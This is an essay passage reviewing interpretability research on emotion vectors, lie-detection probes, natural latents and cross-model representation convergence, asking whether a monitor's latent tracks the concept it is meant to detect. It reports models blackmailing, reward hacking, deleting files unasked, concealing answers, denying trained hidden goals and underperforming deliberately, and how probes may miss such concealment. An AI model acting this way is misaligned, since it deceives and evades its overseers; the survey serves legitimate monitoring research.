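Anthropic's emotion vectors are disputed in a similar way, and the data that could help settle the dispute are unpublished. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, 1,200 for each of 171 emotion words. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each word, subtracted the average over all emotions, and removed patterns that also occur in neutral text. Each result is an emotion vector, a direction in the activations that they interpret as the concept of that emotion.

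The researchers have good evidence that the vectors are more than word detectors. In one test, a user reports taking a dose of Tylenol for back pain, and only the number of milligrams changes. The vectors responded to whether the dose was safe or dangerous. The vectors also affect what the model does. Adding the "blissful" vector to the activations for an activity increased the model's preference for it, and adding "hostile" reduced that preference. Adding more of the "desperate" vector led to more blackmail and more reward hacking (passing a task's test with a shortcut that defeats the task's purpose). The researchers say that some confounds from the stories probably remain.

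Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, used such vectors to study destructive actions, such as deleting files without being asked. Activation of the vectors for positive emotions tended to rise before these actions. Adding the "peaceful" or "relaxed" vector made the actions more common, and adding "frustration" or "paranoia" made them rarer. Anthropic suspects that positive emotions lead the model to act immediately, while negative ones lead it to deliberate first.

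The astrophysicist Hiranya Peiris suggests in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) that the model may instead represent situations, such as being out of options or having a clear way forward. People describe these situations in emotional language, so an emotion vector would pick them up even if the model's behavior depended on the situation and not on any emotion. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model had to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model was stuck and fell when it decided on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris finds these positive emotions odd, since the model had achieved nothing, and thinks the vectors tracked its change from having no way forward to having one.

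This example doesn't settle much, because people who wrongly believe they have finished a proof are satisfied too. The Tylenol test is just as inconclusive. It keeps the wording almost constant, but raising the dose to a dangerous level changes the situation as well as making it more frightening, so both interpretations predict the same result.

Peiris therefore proposes a comparison on cases where the predictions differ. Anthropic also documented episodes in which the model covered something up, for example by widening a confidence interval to make its answer look less suspicious. The company analyzed these episodes with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many separate features, and found that features it had labeled "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active. It did not report what the emotion vectors did. If they stayed flat, an emotion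 monitor would miss this kind of concealment. If they changed along with the other features, that would support the emotion interpretation.

For the failed tasks, Anthropic reported the emotion vectors but not the features. Peiris would check whether features for reward hacking become active before or together with desperation. That would suggest that desperation accompanies the hack without causing it. Peiris also wants to use both vectors and features to study simulated nuclear crises, and cites a study in which three AI models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of such simulations. A model might escalate because it represents a crisis with few options left, in which case an emotion monitor might show nothing unusual.

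The comparison would be worth making even though it can't settle the whole dispute. If the vectors stayed flat, that would show the monitor has a blind spot, but it wouldn't prove that the same vectors track situations in the episodes where they do respond. Peiris thinks Anthropic may already have the results. As of early December 2026, no reply or comparison seems to have been published.

Related work has not settled whether emotion vectors represent emotions or the situations that accompany them. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) reports a similar arrangement of positive and negative emotions in two open models, using stories from two different sources. The arrangement is therefore less likely to come from one set of stories, but any story about desperation also needs a desperate situation. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026),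 emotion vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for random directions. This suggests that the vectors carry some meaning, but the tokens where they peak are a poor guide to it.

In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) removed emotion directions from two small Qwen models and measured how well the models could still tell positive tweets from negative ones. Accuracy fell by 2.39 and 1.10 percentage points more than when they removed random directions with an equally large effect on the activations. On sentences from movie reviews, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant. They conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism".

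### Lie detectors tested against what models believe

The best results so far for a label about a model's internal state come from the research group FAR.AI. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false, and they avoid the word "deception". They count a model as believing a claim if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model states it when it has no reason to say otherwise, or if the model must have learned it to do well in training.

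The probes were fitted on FIBS, a collection of 163,016 conversations in 28 groups. Most of its false statements contradict a well-known fact or something earlier in the conversation, so the labels don't depend on which model is involved. The probes were then tested on lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone.

One test used only multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, and counted that answer as the model's belief. The researchers then gave the model a hint that favored another answer and sampled replies until they had one that followed the hint and one that did not. They added a question asking whether the model would have answered the same way without the answer key. The probes were nearly perfect on Qwen3.5 models with at least 9 billion parameters and did worst on the models with the fewest active parameters. In this test,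 however, the false answer also agrees with the hint, so a probe that detected agreement with the hint might have done equally well.

A second test used 90 politically sensitive questions on which models developed in China are known to give false answers. The researchers kept only the answers that an outside model rated clearly truthful or clearly deceptive. All the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

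The third test used models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny having it. In one comparison, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one of them had it. The probe, a small neural network that reads several layers at once, distinguished the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At a fixed cutoff, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. The text could not have revealed which denials were lies, so this is much stronger evidence for the label than Kumar's nearly perfect scores.

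A probe that reacts when a model denies its hidden goal might be detecting the special training the model had on that subject. Hollinsworth and colleagues have some evidence against this. They trained a model to promote a fictional company to business customers but not to users of the free version. The probe recognized the model's denials to business customers almost perfectly (0.997) but caught only 2% of its denials to free users. The researchers suggest that in the free version the model doesn't believe it has the goal. If so, the probe was right not to react. But the free version was also trained to stay close to the original model, so the traces of special training might be weaker there too.

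The AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the eight models with hidden goals, 0.81 and 0.83 for two others, and 0.63 for a model trained to do badly at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the goal when asked. The AUROC rose to 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the behavior, which gives their explanation some support. But developers who explain a monitor's misses this way need evidence about the model's beliefs that doesn't come from the monitor.

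In the hidden-goal tests, a simpler method worked as well as the probe, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908. The researchers compared how likely the model was to admit the lie with how likely it was to deny it, even when the model would have denied the lie if asked.

These findings weaken the case for pessimism based on Kumar's transfer tests. Earlier researchers had found probes ineffective on seven of these eight models, but the FIBS probes, trained on far more varied data, worked on most of them. A detector trained on cases that are easy to label can sometimes work on cases where labels are hard to get. This gives some support to training a probe for a nuclear alarm on real and falsely reported storms or earthquakes, then applying it to attacks. But even a perfect lie detector would miss an attack that left no trace in the system's data, because the system would not be lying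 when it reported no attack.

### What a nuclear alarm would lack

All these monitors had the same problem as the alarm. The label fitted the original data, but so did another description of what the monitor measured. Researchers used cases where the two descriptions disagreed to test whether the other description was correct. Only some of those cases have counterparts in the history of nuclear warning.

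| Case that separated the label from its companion | Counterpart for a nuclear alarm | Has it happened? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests that resemble cyberattacks | A war scare in the press while the radars stay quiet | yes |
| Correct answers despite an instruction to lie | An exercise that looks like an attack on the displays | yes, in November 1979 |
| Rival trials, where the truth differs from the prescribed answer | An attack that the operators do not notice | no |
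| Harmful requests in very long inputs | An attack among far more ordinary data than any simulation contained | no |

Developers can use the first two rows to catch a latent that goes high for the wrong reason, and they need only cases without an attack to do so. The last two rows need an attack. Jayabahu's remedy of mixed fitting needs labeled examples of deception. Tyagi and Heimersheim's probes learned from very few positive examples, but even they needed at least one.

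Google's tests on long inputs show that false-alarm rates can be misleading by themselves. On ordinary long inputs, the attention probe trained on short ones had a false-alarm rate of 0.0% and the averaging probe had a rate of 0.5%, both lower than the selected design's 1.23%. If Google had not also tested on harmful requests, it would have had reason to prefer the attention probe, which missed almost nine out of ten attacks.

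## Can it be proved that a machine's latent variable matches a human concept?

An attack that the operators did not notice would show whether an alarm tracks the attack itself or the operators' belief about it, but nobody has such a case to test the alarm on. *The Moonrise Problem* expresses the hope that a mathematical proof could replace the missing case. The proof would have to assume that the system predicts well in new conditions. It would also need two other properties, neither of which the post proves.

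The first property is that the data contain a real pattern related to nuclear strategy. In its weakest form, this only means that a model that uses the pattern predicts better than one that assumes as little as possible, which statisticians already have tools to show. The author also wants a correspondence principle, under which any future model must agree with the pattern wherever it has predicted correctly so far. General relativity, for example, has to give almost the same answers as Newton's theory wherever Newton's theory worked, and a version that did not would be a worse theory. With such a principle, developers would know that further learning could not overturn the pattern in familiar conditions.

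The second property is convergent factorization. A system factors out a quantity if it represents that quantity separately from everything else, and the factorization is convergent if many differently built systems would do the same. At the marina, a predictor needs the storm variable to predict the barometer, the photograph and the log. If it stored "storm" mixed up with "day of the week", the day of the week would interfere with all three predictions, so there is some pressure on any good predictor to keep the two separate. Ideally, the systems that share this factorization would include the human brain, which would give developers a reason to think that the machine's variable matches something in people's heads. The author suggests that brain scans might one day confirm the match directly.

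Both properties are still only hoped for. The correspondence principle also applies to a pattern only where it has already predicted correctly, and no pattern has yet predicted a nuclear exchange. Even a complete proof would show only that the latent matches the human concept, which might break down in new conditions. For example, the distinction between "car" and "truck" would break down if manufacturers made vehicles across the whole range between them.

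A reader asked in the comments how convergent factorization relates to natural latents. The most developed mathematics on whether a machine's latent variables match human concepts is about natural latents, and some of it has been proved.

### Mediation and redundancy

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two ideal reasoners, Alice and Bob, who have learned to predict the same two observations, X₁ and X₂. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to everything they might observe, but they may explain it with different latents. For the alarm, Alice could represent the developers and Bob the machine. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, meaning that anyone who knew the value of his could work out the value of hers.

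Their answer uses two conditions. A latent Λ mediates between the observations if they are independent once its value is known:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ).

If X₁ and X₂ are two sets of rolls of a loaded die, the die's bias mediates between them. The first set helps predict the second only because it contains information about the bias, so it doesn't help someone who already knows the bias.

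The other condition is redundancy, which means that each observation determines the latent by itself. There are functions f₁ and f₂ such that

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Any small patch of a photograph of a bicycle's frame reveals the bicycle's color, so the color is redundant over those patches. Wentworth and Lorell call a latent with this property a redund, and a latent that meets both conditions a natural latent.

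Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. If two portions of the gas are some distance apart and each is large enough to reveal the temperature, then the temperature is redundant. It also mediates between the two portions, because collisions between molecules quickly destroy any other information they had about each other.

Real cases meet the conditions only approximately, and Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits of entropy. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin flip has 1 bit of entropy, and a certain outcome has 0. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X₁), the average uncertainty about the latent Λ that remains after seeing X₁, or the same quantity for X₂. The mediation error is how much information X₁ and X₂ still give about each other when Λ is known.

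### Why a mediator determines a redund

The central theorem concerns two latents over the same observations. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is a redund, then Λ determines Λ′.

With two observations and no errors, the proof is short. When the value of Λ is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Both equal Λ′, so they always agree. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies. (If each were 0 or 1 with even chances, they would disagree half the time.) Each value of Λ therefore has only one possible value of Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell describe the same idea as a flow of information. Whatever X₁ and X₂ have in common must pass through the mediator, and the redund is something they have in common.

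With errors, the theorem becomes

H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ mediation error + 2 × redundancy error.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* gives a more compact proof of the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin of unknown bias. Carol starts out treating every possible bias as equally likely. She flips the coin 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The majority side is nearly a redund, because both batches will have the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who has seen only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the theorem, someone who knows the bias has on average at most 0 + 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12, bits of uncertainty about the majority.

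If Alice's latent is natural, it is a redund, so any mediating latent that Bob uses determines it. Conversely, suppose Alice wants this guarantee for every mediating latent Bob might use. X₁ is itself a mediator, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, and X₂ is a mediator for the same reason. Bob could use either one as his latent, so Alice's latent must be a function of each, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents therefore guarantee translation, and they are the only latents that do. Two natural latents over the same observations also determine each other, so they carry the same information.

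This amounts to a proven but limited correspondence principle. Wentworth and Lorell point out that if a scientific concept is a natural latent over two parts of the world, it can still be expressed in any later theory that makes the same correct predictions about those parts and fully explains how they are related.

The theorem shows that Bob's latents contain the information in Alice's, but it doesn't establish convergent factorization. Bob's latents might consist of a million numbers, and Alice's might be an extremely complicated function of them. In *The Plan* (2025), his yearly account of his research, Wentworth writes that we can learn much less from natural latents about how to represent information than about which information has to be passed on. He considers how neural networks come to represent structure in the world a wide-open question. This is a serious gap for an alarm, because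 Sutter and colleagues' theorem implies that finding a variable means little if the function used to find it can be arbitrarily complicated.

### Radar, infrared satellites and seismometers

A commenter on the forum version of *Natural Latents* noted that the human concept only has to be a redund, as long as the machine's latents mediate. So for the alarm, the developers' concept doesn't have to be a full natural latent. However, the commenter cautioned that people often care about things that typical sensor data do not determine.

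Wentworth and Lorell do not apply their conditions to warning systems, but we can try. Suppose a system has an infrared satellite that detects the heat of rocket exhaust, a radar that detects objects once they rise above its horizon, and seismometers that record ground shaking after an explosion. Let Λ be "yes" if someone has initiated a nuclear exchange and "no" otherwise.

This Λ does not mediate between the satellite and the radar. If the answer is "yes" and the satellite has registered forty launches from one region, the radar will probably soon register about forty objects from the same direction, so the two sensors still give information about each other. They also do so when the answer is "no" and somebody tests a missile. A list of all the rockets in flight, with their paths, would come much closer to mediating, but a system could keep such a list without representing whether any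 of the rockets is the start of a war.

Redundancy fails for a simpler reason. Two minutes after the first launch, the satellite has detected the exhaust, but the missiles are still below the radar's horizon and nothing has exploded. The radar and seismic records look just as they do on a quiet night, so any function of the radar data that gave "yes" at that moment would also give "yes" on quiet nights. The redundancy condition can't hold over all three sensors until each has detected the attack. The seismometers can't do so until the first warheads land, perhaps half an hour after a launch from another continent.

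Developers could choose different observations, since the theory leaves the choice open. But the choice affects which latent comes closest to being natural.

| Observations | What each of them reveals by itself | Drawback for an alarm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two newspapers | How much people are talking about nuclear war | Talk often comes without an attack |
| Messages from two military bases | What the officers believe | Officers can be wrong or unaware |
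| Two infrared satellites | Heat that looks like rocket exhaust | The same false source could mislead both |
| Seismic records from two continents | Large explosions | The warning comes after the first warheads |

Each of the proxies is close to a redund over some set of data. War talk is an especially close fit, because almost any newspaper would reveal it. Naturalness therefore can't distinguish the event from the proxies that usually accompany it unless the developers have already chosen observations that distinguish them. The observations that best show whether a nuclear exchange is happening are records made after it has begun to do damage.

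If the system can predict raw data, as assumed, it can also predict what seismometers will record in the next hour. Developers could define the event through those later records and have the alarm sound when the system predicts many nuclear-sized explosions in several countries. They would not have to interpret a hidden variable, which is an advantage, but the alarm would depend entirely on a forecast made in conditions the system had never encountered. Seismic forecasts also would not distinguish an accidental salvo from a deliberate one, and people may not agree on whether an accident counts as "initiating" an exchange.

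### An event too rare for the error allowance

The approximate theorem has another weakness for this purpose. Wentworth and Lorell do not make the following calculation, but it uses only their definitions. Suppose the chance that a nuclear exchange begins on a given day is 0.0001, or about once in 27 years. (This is a number for illustration and not an estimate.) The entropy of the event is then

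0.0001 × log₂(1/0.0001) + 0.9999 × log₂(1/0.9999) ≈ 0.0015 bits.

It is so small because someone who always answers "no" is almost always right.

Suppose the theory allows an error of 0.01 bits. Seeing more data never increases uncertainty on average, so the uncertainty about the event is at most 0.0015 bits whatever data one has. The event therefore passes the redundancy test over any records, even unrelated ones such as lottery numbers. The theorem's conclusion is equally uninformative, because a latent that is always "no" also "determines" the event to within 0.01 bits. Even the 0.12 bits in the example with Carol's coin, a good result for a coin, is about 80 times the entire entropy of the event.

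The table gives the uncertainty that different alarms would leave about an event of this probability.

| Alarm | Remaining uncertainty about the event |
| --- | --- |
| Ignores the event | 0.00147 bits |
| Misses half of all attacks, no false alarms | 0.00079 bits |
| Catches every attack, one false alarm for each real one | 0.00020 bits |
| Misses one attack in ten, no false alarms | 0.00018 bits |
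| Misses one attack in a hundred, no false alarms | 0.00002 bits |

Developers would need a bound of about 0.00018 bits to prove through the theorem that the alarm misses no more than one attack in ten. The bound is the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so if the two errors were equal, each would have to be about 0.00006 bits or less. The third and fourth rows are also almost equal, though most people would much prefer an occasional false alarm to a missed attack. Entropy depends on how often an error happens and how surprising it is, but not on how much harm it does.

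Considering only nights when something has already gone wrong would avoid the small numbers. If half of those nights were the start of an exchange, the event would have an entropy of 1 bit, and an allowance of 0.01 bits would be strict enough that an alarm that never went off falsely could miss only about one attack in 500. But the theorem would require the machine's probabilities to match the developers' for every observation on such nights, and half of those nights would be of a kind that has never occurred.

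### How small can the errors be?

Noise in the sensors limits how well any latent can meet both conditions. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) starts with a fair coin flip and an exact copy of it. The result of the flip is a natural latent over the two, with no errors. The paper then adds noise by replacing the copy with a fresh flip 1% of the time. The two results still share 0.955 bits of information, but only a variable that never changes meets the redundancy condition exactly, because all four combinations are now possible. Since the first result can be heads while the second is either heads or tails, f₂ must give the same answer for heads and for tails, and the same goes for f₁.

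A sequel, *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* (2026), works out how the two errors trade off for a pair of signals that follow a joint normal distribution. It uses a looser measure of the redundancy error, namely how much the second signal still reveals about the latent after the first. If the latent explains all of the correlation ρ between the signals, this error is at least

½ × log₂(1 + ρ) bits.

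For a correlation of 0.9, the minimum is 0.46 bits. It rises towards half a bit as the signals become more alike, and drops to zero only when they are identical. If the latent is allowed to leave some of the correlation unexplained, the best balance for nearly identical signals still leaves both errors at about a fifth of a bit.

A yes-or-no event is not normally distributed, so these figures don't apply directly to the alarm. Coarse categories can do far better than finely graded quantities, just as the coin's majority side does far better than its exact bias. But the result shows that better agreement between two sensors does not always make it easier to find a concept they share. It also suggests that errors as small as 0.00006 bits would be very hard to achieve for any latent that has to track more than a coarse category.

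The looser measure also appears in a failed proof. Wentworth and Lorell distinguish deterministic natural latents, which each observation nearly determines, from stochastic ones. A latent is stochastic if it mediates between the observations and if, once one observation is known, the other adds almost nothing to what is known about the latent. A coin's exact bias meets this definition only roughly. It mediates exactly, but *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* calculates that a second long batch of flips adds about half a bit to what the first reveals about the bias, and that longer batches do not reduce this amount. The bias is much further from being a deterministic natural latent, since neither batch determines it to ten decimal places. Its first binary digit, which shows whether the coin favors heads, is far easier to determine but explains less of what the batches have in common.

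Deterministic natural latents give simpler guarantees, but a theory based on them would be more limited if many stochastic natural latents had no deterministic counterpart. In August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published a proof that a counterpart with comparable errors always exists, under the title *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. One step was invalid, and they could not repair it. The theorems about Alice and Bob did not depend on that proof, because they use the deterministic conditions from the start. But without the proof, there is no assurance that those conditions cover all the important cases.

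In August 2026, *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (Lorell, 2026) restored the result with a proof written with the help of AI models in Lean, a proof language in which a computer checks every step. For any two observations with finitely many values, there is a deterministic latent whose total error is at most 1,771 times that of any stochastic one. A reader who had independently written the same conjecture in Lean confirmed that the proof covers that version too. Commenters lowered the factor to 698 and then to 96, and one showed that it can't be lower than 1.948.

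The size of the factor matters for a rare event. With a factor of 96, the theorem can guarantee deterministic errors below the event's own 0.0015 bits only if the stochastic errors total less than about 0.000015 bits. Lorell describes the proof as unfit for human readers and wants a simpler one with a smaller factor. One contributor doubts that the problem is especially important to the wider research program.

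### Tiny mixtures

All these theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree exactly on the probabilities of the observations. If they agree only approximately, their natural latents can differ substantially. Wentworth and Lorell give a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*.

Alice and Bob disagree about a line that carries a message of a million random bits. Alice is almost certain that the output is a perfect copy of the input. Bob is almost certain that the equipment is broken and the output is unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of one in 2⁵⁰. For Alice, the message is a natural latent with a million bits of information. For Bob, the natural latent is empty because the input and output have nothing in common. In both cases the errors are less than a billionth of a bit.

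The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is only about 50 bits between Alice and Bob. Roughly that much evidence would persuade one of them to adopt the other's view. Yet their latents differ by a million bits, and a longer message could make that difference arbitrarily large. Therefore, no theorem can guarantee that a small divergence between two models means a small difference between their natural latents.

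Several commenters thought things should work this way. One pointed out that a single decisive experiment can change how scientists divide up a subject, even though its result takes few bits to state. Another suggested that a sensible reasoner would keep a separate set of concepts for each hypothesis and then work out which hypothesis is true. These are good replies about how a mind should work, but they don't restore the guarantee, which an alarm needs most when the situation suddenly changes.

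The start of a war would be such a change. If war has a probability of 0.0001, only about 13 bits of evidence are needed to raise that to 0.5. Suppose the developers and the machine make the same predictions about peace, but their predictions about what sensors would register in a war differ by 50 bits. Weighted by the probability of war, the difference is at most 50 × 0.0001, or 0.005 bits, so almost any comparison made before the war would show agreement. Once both gave war a probability close to 1, their predictions would differ by about 50 bits, and the theorems would not establish any connection between their latents.

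One of Wentworth and Lorell's partial repairs is to construct each latent by redrawing each variable at random given the others. In the example with the line, the two latents built this way still differ by about a million bits in how much they reveal about the message, but Alice and Bob agree to within about 100 bits on what any particular value of a latent would imply. A later addition to the post proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but the bound gets worse as the number of variables grows, and the post calls it mediocre. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, the authors' side still acknowledged that the theory is not robust to approximate agreement, though a different version partly avoids the problem.

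### Soares's criticism

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reviewed an earlier stage of this work in *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* (2023). He shares the hope that people could learn to recognize concepts inside an alien mind. He would like concepts such as "tree" and "window" to resemble energy in a gas, a quantity that even a far more intelligent observer would have to use. But he objects that Wentworth's theorems did not support the claims Wentworth made for them in English.

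Soares had two main objections. First, an early theorem about the information that survives over long distances applied only to infinitely many variables, while real systems have finitely many, and its result was not the limit of any useful result about finite cases. Second, another theorem was supposed to explain why a brief summary so often captures everything relevant about a large amount of data, but Soares found that it assumed such a summary exists, which was the hard part to explain.

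Wentworth replied in the comments that the discussions behind the review took place when his estimate of how widely his mathematics applied was at a peak. He conceded that he had "definitely underestimated the difficulty" of extending the results to finite approximations, but doubted that this explained all of their disagreement.

The 2025 theorems answer the first objection. They apply to as few as two observations, including finite ones, and give explicit error bounds. The second objection still applies in a new form. Wentworth and Lorell prove what follows if a natural latent exists, but they say that for many sets of observations none does. Somebody would still have to show that one exists for "a nuclear exchange has been initiated" in data available early enough for a warning.

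A reader of *The Plan* suggests that concepts such as love and humor may be natural for people because of how human minds are built, and that an AI might have no use for them. An AI is more likely to share the concepts of missiles and explosions, since any system that predicts radar and seismic data has to deal with them. It is less likely to share the concept of "initiated", which refers to somebody's decision. Soares expects that a definition of natural concepts loose enough to include windows will also include a great many others, and that which of them a mind uses will depend on its architecture, training and goals.

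## Do machine and human concepts agree in practice, and do they survive new conditions?

Soares expects a mind's concepts to depend on its architecture, training and goals. If so, differently built systems should end up with different concepts, which researchers can check on existing networks. A commenter on *The Moonrise Problem* linked the post to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and judged the follow-up research moderately successful.

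Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's prisoners, who see only the shadows of real things. Pictures and captions are like two sets of shadows of the same world, and a network that learns enough from either should arrive at a similar description of that world. Huh and colleagues expect convergence because few representations suit many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favors simple solutions.

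### Measuring how similar two networks are

Comparing two networks number by number is no use, because each arranges its activations in its own way. Researchers instead compare which items each network treats as similar. Huh and colleagues used captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten others with the most similar activations in a vision model. For its caption, they found the ten other captions with the most similar activations in a language model. They then averaged the overlap between the two lists over all n items:

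score = (1/n) × Σ |Vᵢ ∩ Lᵢ| / 10,

where Vᵢ and Lᵢ are the lists for item i. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbors out of ten. Random lists would have scored about 0.01. Huh and colleagues left open whether the rest of the gap was noise or a real difference.

Other measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items, not only the nearest ones. The best known is centered kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when the two sets of similarities are proportional. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that network size inflates such scores. Networks with more activations per layer get a higher CKA even if they have nothing in common. Deeper networks also score higher, because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have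 more pairs.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions many times and counted only agreement beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correction lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' ability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the nearest-neighbor score's correlation stayed at about 0.85. They concluded that networks increasingly agree on which items are neighbors, but not on the distances between them.

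Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found in *Back into Plato's Cave* that even the agreement on neighbors is coarse. Among a thousand pictures, the nearest neighbors of a car may be the few other vehicles, but among millions, the vision model can find cars in the same pose while the language model finds captions about the same make of car. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) provides a comparison with newer models.

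| Models compared | Number of items | Share of ten nearest neighbors in common |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.135 |
| Vision and language (Koepke and colleagues) | 15 million | 0.008 |
| Two vision or two language models (Koepke and colleagues) | 1 million and 15 million | 0.35–0.62 |
| Vision and language (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.143 |
| Two vision models (Herbst and colleagues) | 1,024 | 0.538 |

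When Koepke and colleagues lengthened the neighbor lists in proportion to the collection's size, agreement between vision and language models stayed stable. The models share broad categories but arrange the details differently. More detailed captions improved agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not explain the whole gap.

The two groups differ on whether better language models still agree more with vision models. Koepke and colleagues found that recent models no longer follow the earlier trend on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Herbst and colleagues also found only a modest correlation of 0.46 on the Wikipedia captions, but it rose to 0.66 on careful descriptions written by people and was 0.59 after they cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Noisy captions seem to have hidden part of the trend. But Herbst and colleagues used only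 1,024 items at a time, so their result doesn't show that the models agree on details. An alarm depends on details because it must distinguish an exercise from an attack, and both belong to the same broad category.

### Moving a concept from one network to another

The strongest recent evidence for convergence comes from experiments that change what a network does. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) calculated, for each word, the direction in a network's activations that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They then compared the similarities between these directions across 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the average CKA, a measure of how closely two models' similarities match, was 0.78 out of a maximum of 1. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002.

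They then fitted a rotation on 6,000 words to turn one model's directions into another's, and tested it on 300 other words. Adding a rotated direction to the receiving model affected about 2,500 other words much as that model's own direction did, with a correlation of 0.72 to 0.78. In another test, they took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from language models, most of which were trained only on text, and added it to the representation of half of a picture in a model that also processes images. Across many such pairs of objects, the receiving model named the new object in that half in 92% of tests.

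That model had learned from pictures and text together, which may have helped. In image classifiers that had never seen text, a rotated direction had only about 20 to 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. About two-thirds of the effect also went to related classes, as if a signal for "dog" mostly meant "animal". A direction for "nuclear attack" transferred this way might mostly represent "military activity". Murphy and Brostow also worked mainly with single common words, so their results may not extend to whole statements such as "a nuclear exchange has been initiated".

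*The Moonrise Problem* treats the comparison with the human brain as the most important one. Huh and colleagues cite studies that found substantial similarity between networks and brains, and others in which networks judged the similarity of pictures much as people do. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) treats brain activity as a third projection of the same underlying reality and examines whether the factors that should make networks converge also make them more similar to brains. Even clear evidence that they do would show overall agreement, not agreement on the specific concept of a nuclear exchange.

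### Do the same features appear in every training run?

Sparse autoencoders, which Anthropic used to look for concealment, allow a comparison of individual features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random numbers that training starts from and checked which features had a close counterpart in the next run. For an autoencoder with 131,000 features trained on the language model Llama 3 8B, only 30% did. On a much smaller model, about 35% of a run's features appeared in none of eight other runs.

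Some of the missing features were meaningful. One run had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would be active. The feature matched with it in another run responded to fragments of words, often in foreign text. The features that were active least often tended to have no counterpart, though some frequently active ones were missing too.

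Later results are more favorable. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on the older model GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The features that almost never reappeared were active on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Many responded to superficial patterns such as word fragments, and removing them barely affected GPT-2's predictions. Together, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided that region differently. So the information may still be present when a feature is missing, but a developer who attached an alarm to an unstable feature might not find it again after retraining the autoencoder.

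*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) reports an average similarity of 0.80 between matched features from different runs. This conflicts less with Paulo and Belrose's figure of 30% than it appears to, because they counted features above a cutoff and used a different model. Song and colleagues also found that a feature's consistency depends on its frequency.

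*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one set of features for four small language models. This shared set captured 96.6% as much of the variation in the models' activations as separate sets did, and all four models used most of the features about equally. This shows that the models can share a set of features. Because the training rewards features that work for every model, it doesn't show that each model would develop the same features if trained on separately.

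### Why overall agreement leaves a rare concept open

All these scores are averages, so a rare concept hardly affects them. If two networks have all ten neighbors in common for 1,023 of 1,024 items and none in common for the remaining item, their score is still 0.999. Two systems could therefore get a nearly perfect score even if they disagree completely about the event an alarm is meant to detect.

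Rare concepts are also less likely to get their own feature. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that, in Claude 3 Sonnet, the chance of finding a feature for a concept passed 50% when the concept's frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use. For the largest autoencoder, that threshold was about one in 12 million. Nuclear war probably passes it as a topic because people write about it often. Even if every model had a feature for the topic, it's possible that none would have a feature for the event itself.

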